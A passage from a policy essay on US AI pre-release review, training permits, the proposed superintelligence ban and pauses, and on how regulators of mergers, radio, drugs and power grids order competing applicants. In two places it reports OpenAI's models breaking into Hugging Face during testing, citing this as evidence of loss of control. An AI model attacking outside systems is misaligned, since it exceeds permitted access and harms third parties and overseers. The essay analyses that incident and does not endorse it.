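Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, opposes formal regulation. He says it would strangle innovation and be obsolete 48 hours after officials finished writing it, The Straits Times reports. The obsolescence argument is stronger against writing technical tests into law than against setting a deadline, because a 30-day limit doesn't become obsolete when models improve. De Mooy would also let officials update the criteria.

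Some critics of regulation also dislike the present arrangement. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

De Mooy's five questions don't cover the order in which officials should examine competing models. The order would matter less if reviews had a firm deadline counted from the date of filing, because a developer at the back of the queue could still release on a known date. Without that deadline, a busy team could give one company an advantage by opening its file first.

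### Reviews since August

The framework may have delayed OpenAI again before anyone had used it. Early in August, Ramkumar reported that the company had recently put off its latest class of tools while the administration finished the document, a delay that no review clock would count.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September. It was the first model to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk, so it would be a natural candidate for review. The government was still sending companies letters with the names of cleared partners on 17 September. Some of those letters may concern Astra, but the index of withheld records, as Bot Mutiny describes it, doesn't show which models the letters cover.

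Google was more open about its contact with the government. When it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it limited the model to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and said it was voluntarily giving the government early access, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google planned to release the model more widely after gathering feedback from testers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on Fairwind, its trusted access programme.

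Google presented the limited release as its own safety decision, so it is hard to tell how much the framework delayed Argon, if at all. A developer that would have spent a month with selected testers anyway would not be delayed by letting officials test the model during the same month.

On 3 December, administration officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord in September. They set targets for each company to hire an external auditor by 31 December and for an independent board committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These steps concern the companies' internal controls and don't alter the 30-day window.

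Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so Congress may change the rules next. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. The reported changes do not include a waiting period before release.

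## Permits to train and pauses for every developer

The American review window opens once a developer has a model to hand over. Requiring a permit to train imposes a standstill earlier, since the developer may not start the training run until an authority agrees. Some lawmakers and researchers would go further and stop all large runs at once, at least until such an authority exists.

### Judging a model that does not exist yet

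Officials can test a model before its release by questioning it, trying to break its safeguards and measuring how much it helps someone build a weapon. Before a training run, they have only the developer's plan, including how much computation it intends to use, what abilities it expects the model to have and when it would stop training.

The forecast of abilities is the weakest part of an application for a training permit. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as they add computation. But an official can't infer from a smaller error whether the model will be able to break into a hospital's network. An authority that has to decide on a forecast alone may approve almost every well-prepared plan or refuse almost every large training run.

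A staged permit would reduce the problem. The authority could approve the first tenth of a run, test the partly trained model, and then decide about the rest. If the computers stood idle for ten days during each of three tests, the run would take 30 days longer. Continuing to train during the tests would avoid this delay, but the authority would then be testing an outdated version of the model.

Some accidents happen before release, which is a reason to intervene this early. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company was still testing them, so a bar on release would not have prevented the attack. Refusing a permit also costs the developer less if it has not yet paid for the training run.

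Developers are more tempted to file early for a training permit than for pre-release review. They can write a training plan months before their computers arrive, while a pre-release filing requires a model that is at least nearly finished.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House) on 23 September 2026. It combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a permit system.

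The ban covers superintelligence, which the bill defines as either a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or any system that could work out and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The first definition was wider three weeks earlier. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from 3 September, included any system that could match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Models already on sale might have met that test. Under the definition in the sponsors' later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system must exceed people across most domains.

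The bill also bans systems with certain "precursor" characteristics. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Existing chatbots can deceive people, so a strict regulator could read this clause as covering them, although Casar has promised that nobody will take away people's ChatGPT.

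#### The pause and the permits

The pause would cover "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The European Union presumes systemic risk at about the same level, and California's threshold is ten times higher. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

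This condition has no set date. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it mostly absorbed existing agencies. The new AI department would have to recruit AI specialists and write rules on a subject where experts disagree. A president who disliked the department or wanted the pause to last could leave its posts empty, which would prolong the pause.

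Afterwards, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, Roll Call reports. It is unclear from that description whether officials must approve the plans before training starts. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* describes the bill as requiring federal permission to train.

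The secretary who leads the department would alone set and update the definition of advanced AI, through what The News International calls a rolling threshold. Senator Hawley's bill, S. 2938, instead starts at 10²⁶ operations and, according to Congress Docket, requires Congress to approve any new definition that the secretary of energy proposes. A secretary acting alone can respond faster when training methods improve, but could also make a training run illegal after it has begun.

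#### What the sponsors' descriptions leave out

The one-page summary and the press releases contain no rule for training runs already under way, no deadline for decisions and no order for competing applications.

An immediate pause on development most naturally includes training runs that have already begun. Sanders's March 2026 bill on data centers was more explicit, since congress.wiki describes it as a ban on "starting or continuing" construction. The same wording applied to training would make clear that a pause covers runs already under way. Legislators would still have to decide when a run begins, because developers reserve computers and make small trial runs for months beforehand. Hawley's bill defines a developer to include anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", according to the text published by the U.S. Congress.

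Without a deadline, an applicant would have to keep waiting if the department was late, as in China. The lack of a priority rule would matter most on the day the pause ended, when every developer could apply at once. If six developers applied that day and one team reviewed the applications in turn, taking 30 days for each, the last developer would wait 180 days for an answer.

#### Penalties and prospects

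People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could lose their charters and have to surrender their technology to the government for destruction, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty", which would force a company to dissolve, according to MeriTalk. The News International reports that individual employees could also face a ten-year ban from the industry.

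Penalties this heavy would deter a large developer better than fines it can easily afford. But officials might hesitate to dissolve a company whose models run in thousands of hospitals and banks, so suspending its charter for a few months could be a more credible threat.

The bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause to top their agenda "on day one". The sponsors must reintroduce the bill in January, and it is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support it. President Trump would probably veto it, since he told the United Nations in September that he would not stifle AI. Few bills attract the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

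### Two proposals from outside government

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades, and the United States and China would lead it.

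The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ must first report it to an international technical body and submit the code and an estimate of the computation. If the body doesn't respond within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, but the body can extend that deadline. Smaller runs need no approval.

To check compliance, countries would track AI chips and require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, 16 of them would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A cheat could therefore hide a small run on one unmonitored cluster, but would have to link many such clusters to finish a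 banned run in a reasonable time.

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed licences in *A Narrow Path* (2024), which aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. A developer would need a licence to train a frontier model, and would have to justify in advance why the model would be safe. The regulator would set the threshold in computation and could lower it as training methods improved. Operators of large data centers would also need licences and would have to identify their customers, which would give the regulator a way to detect unlicensed training runs. ControlAI also works with legislators on national bans, including one proposed in Britain, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

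MIRI's draft bans large training runs outright, so developers would have almost no frontier permits to compete for. Under ControlAI's licences, developers could keep racing under supervision, at least below the level of the banned abilities, so the speed and order of the regulator's decisions would matter much more.

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft from the Center for AI Policy, gave Congress a model for the second approach in 2024. It combined permits with several risk levels, hardware monitoring, a new federal agency and emergency powers, as thezvi describes in *RTFB*.

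### Two developers when a pause begins

A general pause may not be neutral, even though it applies to everyone, because developers are at different stages when it begins. Suppose a training run takes 120 days and a 180-day pause begins on day 0, when one developer, Alder, has 30 days of training left and another, Birch, is just starting. Without the pause, Alder would finish 90 days before Birch.

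| Rule | Alder finishes | Birch finishes | Alder's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | day 30 | day 120 | 90 days |
| Freeze both runs, then resume | day 210 | day 300 | 90 days |
| Freeze both, and both resume at twice the speed | day 195 | day 240 | 45 days |
| Let Alder finish, freeze Birch | day 30 | day 300 | 270 days |
| Both start again from nothing on day 180 | day 300 | day 300 | none |

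Freezing both runs seems fairest because it preserves Alder's 90-day lead, but that lead may shrink if the developers keep buying computers during the pause. If both double their stock in those six months, the rate Gan assumes, and can use all of it for the interrupted runs, Alder saves 15 days and Birch saves 60. A freeze therefore tends to help whoever has more work left. Alder would also still have a model that is three-quarters trained, which may already be nearly as capable as the finished one. If the freeze stops training but lets Alder's staff use the unfinished model, Alder gains an advantage the table doesn't show.

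Letting Alder finish avoids wasting an almost complete run, but it triples Alder's lead and produces the world's most advanced model during the pause. If the legislature exempts every run that has begun, Birch may finish too, on day 120, and the pause affects only later models.

Developers would know about such an exemption in advance. Sanders and Casar announced their bill 20 days before they introduced it, and Congress would probably need months to pass it. In that time, any developer with spare computers could start the largest run it could plausibly call its next model. A legislature could prevent this by exempting only runs that began before the bill was announced.

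Making both developers start again from nothing favours Birch, which loses no work and gains 90 days on Alder. If computing costs $2 million a day, Alder loses $180 million. Alder's engineers would still remember which settings worked, so its second attempt might finish a little earlier. Inspectors would also have to verify that Alder had deleted every copy of the unfinished model, which is hard to prove.

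Another possibility is to let Alder complete its run but bar it from using or releasing the model until day 180. This wastes no computing and gives officials five months to test a real model, and they could use the results to write the rules that end the pause. But Alder would release 120 days before Birch instead of 90, and the arrangement works only if Alder really can't use the model before then.

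### Can a computation threshold hold?

All of these proposals use computation because an authority can measure it in advance. A developer has to book computers, pay for electricity and obtain chips. But computation is only a stand-in for what a model can do, and developers can weaken the connection between the two in several ways.

#### Better algorithms

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that rate continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. A fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations would then miss models as capable as those that take 10²⁶ today.

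The authority can lower the threshold, but each reduction covers more developers. At the speeds assumed above, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes 10,000 H100s about a month, while a run of 10²⁴ takes 1,000 H100s the same time. Many companies and some universities could do the smaller run. An office set up to examine half a dozen plans a year might receive hundreds, and it would be harder to identify the dangerous ones.

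MIRI's draft would keep the threshold effective for longer by also banning research that brings superintelligence closer, including some work on algorithms. The ban would also require governments to supervise what people write and discuss, which is far more intrusive than counting chips and much harder to verify.

#### Split runs

A developer that wants to use 4 × 10²⁵ operations under a limit of 10²⁵ could run five jobs of 8 × 10²⁴, each continuing from where the last one stopped. A rule that counts all the computation behind a model easily prevents this, but it is less effective if the developer trains five specialist models separately and joins them into one system, or spreads the jobs among companies that appear unconnected.

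A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. The small model gains some of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation. During a pause, a company with a strong existing model could do this legally unless the rule also counted the computation used to train the large model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders treat a suspended model's successors in a similar way.

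Detecting violations depends on inspecting data centers as well as reading developers' reports. An inspector who knows that a company's chips performed 4 × 10²⁵ operations last quarter can ask what the operations were for, even if every reported run was below the limit. The company may have a legitimate explanation, because it can use the same chips to serve customers.

#### Further training of an existing model

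Developers improve finished models by training them further, often with a small fraction of the original computation. If a law counts only the new computation, the owner of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could add 9 × 10²⁴ more without a permit. A pause written this way would favour companies that already had the best models when it began.

Counting all training since the start has the opposite fault, because once a model passes the threshold, even an afternoon's work to correct its medical advice would need permission. MIRI's draft avoids both problems by giving further training its own limit of 10²³ operations. A permit system could similarly count the total but ignore small additions, provided it also added those up over a year.

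Rules about training don't cover a developer that gets better results by letting a finished model work longer on each question or by giving it better tools. The threshold can still be useful for deciding whom to examine, but it is too unreliable to be the only test of danger, so the Sanders–Casar bill also bans particular abilities. Officials can test for those abilities only after some training has taken place, which means the permit and the ban have to work together.

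### The argument over pausing at home

Supporters of an American pause base their case on the companies' own admissions. Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make more advanced products. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and claims that none has taken meaningful steps to honour the promise. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill.

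Competition is a more direct reason for a law. A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to advance, so even a company that wants to stop may continue. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. A domestic law can provide that assurance about domestic companies, but not about other countries. It would bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same day, which would help most at the intermediate levels of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

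Opponents of a pause, such as the technology think tank ITIF (2026), argue that China would not stop just because the United States did, so a pause would give China a strategic advantage without removing the danger. If Chinese developers are only about four months behind and keep their present speed, a one-year pause would put them well ahead. They might slow down without newer American models to learn from, but relying on that would be rash.

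ITIF also objects that AI's benefits are already tangible while its worst risks remain speculative, and that safety research should proceed alongside more capable models. The July attack on Hugging Face makes it harder to call loss of control speculative, at least on a small scale. The objection about safety research is stronger, because researchers learn about a model's faults by studying it, and a pause limits them to older models. Supporters of a pause can answer that safety researchers have plenty to do on existing models and are falling behind.

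The longer a pause lasts, the more computers developers can collect before training resumes. If they collect them for two years and then all begin training on the same day, the first new models could be a much larger step than any before. A pause that also limited chip purchases, or let developers resume in stages, would make that step smaller.

Sanders answers the objection about China by citing arms control and Ronald Reagan's willingness to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad. But Reagan deployed new missiles in Europe while he negotiated, so his example supports a treaty better than stopping first. John F. Kennedy is a closer example of stopping first. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other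 states refrained, and a test-ban treaty followed within two months.

A pause on Kennedy's terms would start at once but lapse if Chinese developers continued large training runs. This would answer much of ITIF's objection while keeping the benefit of stopping the American companies together. It would require a way to monitor Chinese data centers and an agreed standard, set in advance, for how much evidence would end the pause. Otherwise the companies that most wanted to resume would have a strong incentive to report that China had already broken it.

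## Who goes first when applicants compete

If six developers apply for training permits on the day a pause ends, somebody has to decide whose plan officials will read first. The American AI bills hardly address this, except that S. 5616 would have given priority to second reviews. Regulators of mergers, radio, medicines and power grids have dealt with it for decades, and companies in each industry have worked hard to get around the rules.

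### The standstill in merger control

Large companies that want to merge in the European Union must notify the European Commission, and they may not complete the deal until the Commission clears it. The first phase of the review lasts 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer concessions or a member state asks to take over the case. If the Commission still has serious doubts, it opens a second phase of 90 working days, which can be extended to 125. It can pause the review period when the companies fail to supply information. If the Commission misses its deadline, the merger counts as approved.

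The American waiting period is 30 days for most deals under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Before it ends, the reviewing agency can demand more documents, and the companies must then wait until 30 days after both have substantially complied. Collecting the documents can take months, so the wait depends partly on how fast the companies work. When the period ends, they may complete the merger unless the agency persuades a court to stop them.

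In the EU, companies that complete a merger too early risk a fine of up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover. In the US, the penalty is a little over $50,000 a day, which a large company might well regard as a cost of doing business. Three oil companies paid $5.6 million in January 2025, a US record at the time.

The telecoms company Altice broke the European standstill before it formally owned PT Portugal. It agreed to buy the company in December 2014, and the European Commission cleared the purchase in April 2015. The Commission later found that the contract had given Altice a veto over some of PT Portugal's ordinary business decisions, and that Altice had influenced a marketing campaign and received confidential commercial information. In 2018 it fined Altice €124.5 million. Altice appealed twice. The courts upheld the findings that it had notified the purchase late and broken the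 standstill, but by November 2023 they had reduced the total fine to about €115 million.

A merger standstill can cover the companies' conduct as well as the closing of the deal. A law barring the release of AI models would need similarly careful wording, because a developer could give a large customer most of the benefit of a new model without announcing a release.

### Two disk-drive mergers, one day apart

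The European merger rules contain no explicit priority rule, but the Commission applied one in 2011, when two pairs of hard-disk manufacturers asked to merge at almost the same time. Seagate wanted Samsung's disk-drive business (European Commission, *Case No COMP/M.6214*, 2011), and Western Digital wanted Hitachi's (European Commission, *Case No COMP/M.6203*, 2011).

| In 2011 | Seagate and Samsung | Western Digital and Hitachi |
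|---|---|---|
| First contact with the Commission | 14 March | 10 March |
| Public announcement | 19 April | 7 March |
| Formal notification | 19 April | 20 April |
| Separate suppliers assumed before the merger | Five | Four |
| Decision | 19 October | 23 November |
| Conditions | None | Sale of a business making 3.5-inch drives |

Seagate notified its merger first, and that decided priority, although Western Digital was ahead on every other date. The Commission judged Seagate's merger as if Western Digital's did not exist, then judged Western Digital's as if Seagate had already acquired Samsung. That left three suppliers of 3.5-inch drives for desktop computers, and Western Digital's deal would have reduced them to two.

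Western Digital had to sell a working business, with designs, patents and staff, before it could buy Hitachi's storage business. The package included a factory in China, according to the Australian competition authority (ACCC) in *Western Digital Corporation proposed acquisition of Hitachi Global Storage Technologies Holdings Ltd*. Western Digital's first offer, on 3 October, was a collection of production lines, licences and employees that had never operated as one business. The European Commission doubted that a buyer could make it work, and Western Digital improved the offer several times over the next 25 days. It also had to find a buyer that the Commission approved of. Most of the companies that the Commission consulted could think of only one, Toshiba, which bought the business. That purchase needed its own notification, which the Commission cleared after 27 days, according to its *Case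 No COMP/M.6531* (2012).

#### The arguments over the order

At first Western Digital asked the Commission to consider the two mergers together. It later argued that the Commission should ignore Seagate's deal, because Western Digital had been first to sign and announce its own deal and to approach the Commission.

The Commission rejected a combined assessment because it might have had to choose which merger to prohibit, and the law gave it no criteria for choosing. It might even have prohibited both, although one of them alone would have been harmless. It rejected the signing date because companies can keep a signed agreement secret, then reveal it and claim priority over a merger that officials had been examining for months. It also rejected the date of first contact because companies would start confidential talks long before they had a proper case to present, just to reserve a place.

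That leaves the date of formal notification, which is at least easy to establish. But an authority can influence this date too. Western Digital complained that during the preliminary talks the Commission had asked for more information than the official form required. If those requests delayed its notification by even two days, Western Digital lost first place because of them. It also couldn't have known that it was in a race, because the Commission, which had been talking to both companies for five weeks, had to keep each company's deal confidential from the other.

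Western Digital went to court over the rule but withdrew its appeal in September 2012, according to MLex's *General Court* (2012), so the judges never ruled on it.

#### What the single day cost

IT World Canada probably overstated the effect of filing order when it said that Western Digital would likely have avoided any concessions by filing one day earlier. Western Digital argued much the same. The Commission found that the merger would harm competition in 3.5-inch drives for desktops, for consumer electronics and for business servers. In the European Commission's *Opinion of the Advisory Committee on Mergers* (2011), national officials agreed that Samsung had little or no presence in the consumer electronics and business server markets. Western Digital would therefore have faced nearly the same rivals in those two markets whichever merger came first. An earlier filing might have removed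 the objection about desktop drives but left the other two.

The American outcome also suggests that the order wasn't the only factor. American law has no equivalent priority rule, yet American authorities cleared Seagate's deal unconditionally, as Australian Competition Law notes, and made Western Digital sell assets to Toshiba.

### Radio stations and satellites

In March 1944 the Fetzer Broadcasting Company applied to build a station in Grand Rapids, Michigan, at 1230 kilocycles. In May Ashbacker Radio, which owned a station in nearby Muskegon, applied to move to the same frequency. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could not grant both because the signals would have interfered. According to Chen's summary of the facts in *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission*, the FCC granted Fetzer's application in June without a hearing. On the same day it scheduled a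 hearing for Ashbacker.

In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court held that when two applications cannot both be granted, the FCC must hear both before it grants either. The FCC had granted Fetzer a permit and offered Ashbacker, the competing applicant, a hearing afterward. The majority reasoned that this hearing came too late to be worth much, because Ashbacker would now have to displace an established licensee, which was much harder than competing with another applicant. The dissent replied that the FCC could still modify Fetzer's permit if Ashbacker later made the better case.

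To hear all the applicants together, the FCC needed a deadline, because otherwise each new rival could reopen the contest. It therefore adopted cut-off dates. It then had to compare the applicants, which often took years. In the 1980s it tried lotteries for mobile-phone licences and received hundreds of thousands of applications, many from people who had no intention of running a telephone network and hoped to sell any licence they won. In 1993 Congress authorised the FCC to auction licences.

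#### Two queues for satellites

In 2003, the FCC adopted two ways of ordering satellite applications. It used filing date for geostationary satellites, because each one stays above one point on the equator and needs a particular position there. The first qualified applicant got the position, and applicants could not sell their place in the queue.

Constellations in lower orbits can often share frequencies, and the FCC considered their applications in common rounds. One company's application opened a round, the FCC announced a closing date, and everyone who filed by then got equal rights to spectrum. OneWeb's application opened such a round in 2016, and SpaceX joined before it closed that November. The FCC still approved OneWeb's plan about nine months before SpaceX's, but the earlier approval did not give OneWeb a lasting lead, and SpaceX went on to build a far larger constellation.

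Applying for a satellite license costs little compared with building a satellite, which tempts companies to reserve positions and frequencies they may never use. The FCC therefore required successful applicants to post a bond, which they lost if they missed construction milestones. Under its 2015 rules, the bond started at $1 million and rose over time to $3 million for a geostationary satellite or $5 million for a constellation. An operator had five years to get a geostationary satellite working. For a constellation, it had to have half the satellites working within six years and all of them within nine.

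### Medicines

#### Camping outside the regulator

American law rewards generic drug companies for challenging patents. A company applying to sell a copy of a brand-name drug can claim that a patent on the drug is invalid or that its copy doesn't infringe the patent. The first to apply with such a claim can get 180 days in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not approve later challengers. Its only competitor during that time may be the brand-name drug, so applying first can be very valuable.

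For years the FDA granted 180-day exclusivity only to first applicants that had won a lawsuit brought by the patent owner. Just three applicants qualified between 1984 and 1998. After the courts rejected that interpretation, more than 60 applications received exclusivity by mid-2003, according to the FDA's *180-Day Exclusivity When Multiple ANDAs Are Submitted on the Same Day* (2003).

Companies could often work out the first possible filing day in advance, so they began to line up outside an FDA building. Some camped there for more than three weeks, until the property owners banned the queues. In July 2003 the FDA announced that everyone who filed a substantially complete application on the first day would count as a first applicant and share the exclusivity. It preferred this to a lottery or a time stamp, which would have made the result partly random. It also saw no public health reason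 to reward someone for filing seconds before a rival.

The 180 days start for all the first applicants when one of them begins selling the drug. Under the 2003 guidance, a court ruling on the patent could also start them. If the FDA approves another first applicant's drug 60 days later, that company shares the remaining 120 days. Congress wrote the first-day rule into the statute in December 2003.

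Patents can appear on the FDA's list after a generic company has already applied, so companies still raced, sending in one challenge after another in the hope that one would arrive first. FDA Law Blog's *Rules?* (2024) describes the FDA's response. Under a 2016 rule, no challenge may arrive before the first working day after the patent's listing, and everyone who files on that day ties.

Some companies also worried about rivals that filed first and repaired their applications later. *The Law of 180-Day Exclusivity* (Lietzan and Post, 2016) reports that the FDA declined to set a general test for when repairs were so extensive that an application should lose its place. The agency relied mainly on its practice, since 1992, of refusing applications that lacked complete data showing that the copy works like the original, if approval required such data.

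#### When the first applicant doesn't move

Under the original law, a first applicant could block later applicants by doing nothing. The FDA's *Small Business Assistance 180-Day Generic Drug Exclusivity* explains that if no court ruled on the patent and the company didn't start selling, its 180 days of exclusivity never began, and the FDA could not approve a later application even if the product was ready.

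With some exceptions, the 2003 law takes exclusivity away from a first applicant that doesn't get at least tentative approval within 30 months, or that fails to start selling within certain time limits. The lost exclusivity never passes to the next company in line, so nobody gains by being second. But in a later study of generic drugs approved between 2010 and 2017, the FDA found that some patent settlements still effectively "park" the exclusivity and keep other generics off the market.

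#### A faster review for sale

A company with a new drug can also buy a faster review. In 2007 Congress authorized the FDA to award a priority review voucher to a company that wins approval for a drug against certain neglected diseases, and it later added rare childhood diseases. The voucher cuts the FDA's target for reviewing another drug from ten months to six, and the company can use it or sell it.

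Sanofi and Regeneron bought a priority review voucher for $67.5 million in 2014, or about $560,000 for each day saved. They applied for approval of their cholesterol drug about three months after Amgen, which had applied for a rival drug in late August of that year. With the voucher, they won American approval in July 2015, 34 days before Amgen. The voucher may not have been worth the money, though, because Amgen's drug later outsold theirs.

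The voucher at least rewards useful work, since its first owner had to develop a drug that patients needed and that might otherwise have earned very little. Other applicants bear part of the burden, because FDA staff who hurry one review have less time for the rest.

#### Do early entrants get approved faster?

Even without vouchers, a drug's place in the order seems to affect how long its review takes. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and colleagues, begins by modelling a regulator that is unsure how good each drug is and learns more by waiting. The model predicts that the first drugs for a disease will be treated more favourably than later ones, even when the later ones are better.

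There are two possible reasons. Established companies may have captured the regulator, so that it acts in their interest. Or the cause may be pressure from patients. If a disease has no treatment, patients press hard for the first drug, and the regulator approves it on less evidence. Once that drug is on sale, the pressure falls and the regulator can take longer over the next.

Carpenter and colleagues tested the prediction with a duration analysis, a statistical method that relates the features of each new-drug application to its time until approval. A one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry was associated with about 3.6 more months of review. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from first to second place adds as much delay as going from second to fourth. The pattern fit the patient-based explanation better than the capture-based one. It appeared stronger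 after Congress tightened drug regulation in 1962, and the researchers found no change after 1992, when the FDA began to charge fees and work to deadlines.

The result is an association, and later drugs may take longer for other reasons, such as weaker evidence of benefit. The pattern also may not hold for every regulator. It has been the reverse for high-risk medical devices, where the first device of a new type typically spent about seven months longer in review than the next one. Officials have to work out what to test on an unfamiliar device, and the next applicant benefits from what they learned.

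### Power grids

Before a new power station in the United States can connect to the grid, the grid operator has to study whether the connection would overload nearby lines and who should pay for stronger ones. Operators traditionally took requests in order of arrival. Pierce Atwood's *FERC Makes Meaningful Revisions to Interconnection Process with Order No. 2023* describes the three studies each request went through: a preliminary look at feasibility, a detailed study of the effects on the system, and a design for the necessary construction.

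Suppose three wind farms are waiting to connect to the grid, and the first would need a new $50 million line. If it withdraws, the second may need that line itself, which would raise its costs and force the operator to repeat its study. If the second also withdraws, the third faces the same problem. *How FERC Order 2023 Impacts the Generation Interconnection Process*, by the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell, explains that this is why studying projects one by one makes both timing and cost volatile.

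Withdrawals were common because a place in the queue was cheap. A company unsure of the best site could apply to connect at five, wait for the results and drop four. By the end of 2022, the projects waiting for a connection had more capacity than all the country's operating power stations, and only about a fifth of the projects that joined queues between 2000 and 2017 had been built.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) changed the system with Order 2023 on 28 July 2023 and clarified the order in March 2024, according to FERC's *Explainer Interconnection Final Rule 2023-A*. Grid operators now accept connection requests during a set window, study them as one group, and divide the cost of new lines among the group's members. Applying early in the window gives no advantage, but earlier groups still rank ahead of later ones.

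To join a group, a company must show that it controls at least 90 percent of the land it needs, and it pays deposits that grow as the studies advance. It may owe a penalty if it withdraws and raises costs for others. The operator has 150 days to finish the group study and pays a penalty if it is late. Previously, it only had to make reasonable efforts. Advanced Energy United, an industry association, calls the new system "first-ready, first-served", which is slightly misleading because readiness gets a project into the group but not ahead of the others in it.

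Restudies still happen, because when members leave a group, the operator may have to repeat the study for everyone who remains.

### Five orders for AI reviews

Suppose an AI authority has one examining team, which becomes free on day 30, and each review takes 30 days. Three developers are waiting. Alder filed on day 0 but added its safety-test results only on day 28. Birch submitted a complete file on day 10, and Cedar on day 20. Cedar's model looks the most dangerous, followed by Birch's and then Alder's. Cedar would also pay the most for a quick review, followed by Alder and then Birch.

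| Order of review | Alder may release | Birch may release | Cedar may release |
|---|---|---|---|
| By filing date | day 60 | day 90 | day 120 |
| By readiness | day 120 | day 60 | day 90 |
| As a group with one release date | day 120 | day 120 | day 120 |
| Most dangerous first | day 120 | day 90 | day 60 |
| Highest payment first | day 90 | day 120 | day 60 |

Except for the group, every order produces the same three dates and changes only which developer gets which date. A second team would bring the dates forward to days 60, 60 and 90, and a third would let all three developers release on day 60. The FCC could not have added a second 1230-kilocycle frequency in Michigan, but an AI authority can hire more examiners if it finds people with the right skills. A priority rule for AI reviews is therefore mostly a way to cope with a shortage of examiners.

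#### Filing date

Ranking applicants by filing date is easy to administer and hard to dispute, which was the Commission's main reason for using it in 2011. But it rewards filing early, even before a model is finished, as the worked example of competing developers showed. The FDA's experience suggests two fixes. An authority can refuse files that lack essential data, and it can treat all files from the same day or week as tied.

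The second applicant has more to lose in a merger review than in an AI review. Seagate's approval changed the market in which the Commission judged Western Digital, so Western Digital could lose part of its business by coming second. If examiners approve Alder's model, Birch's model is no more dangerous than before and has to pass the same test, so Birch loses only time. This makes a crude rule easier to accept for AI than for mergers, provided the wait is short.

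#### Readiness

Putting complete files first penalises placeholder files and stops one developer's missing paperwork from delaying everyone else. But if a file is complete only when all safety tests are finished, a developer can get a better place in the queue by testing less. The authority could instead accept files once training has ended, as suggested earlier, and move a developer back if its test results miss a fixed deadline.

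Land is also easier to check than a model, because an inspector can read a lease, but a developer can keep adjusting a model after declaring it finished. The authority would therefore have to take a fixed copy of the model when the developer files and treat a substantially changed version as a new application.

FERC needed deposits and penalties partly because a withdrawal raises costs for other projects in the queue. When an AI developer withdraws, the developers behind it move up. Deposits would still discourage frivolous filings, but one large enough to deter a frontier developer might exclude a start-up. FERC scales its deposits to the project, and an AI authority could scale its own to the cost of training. A deposit of 1% would be $10 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train and $100,000 for one that cost $10 million.

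#### Groups

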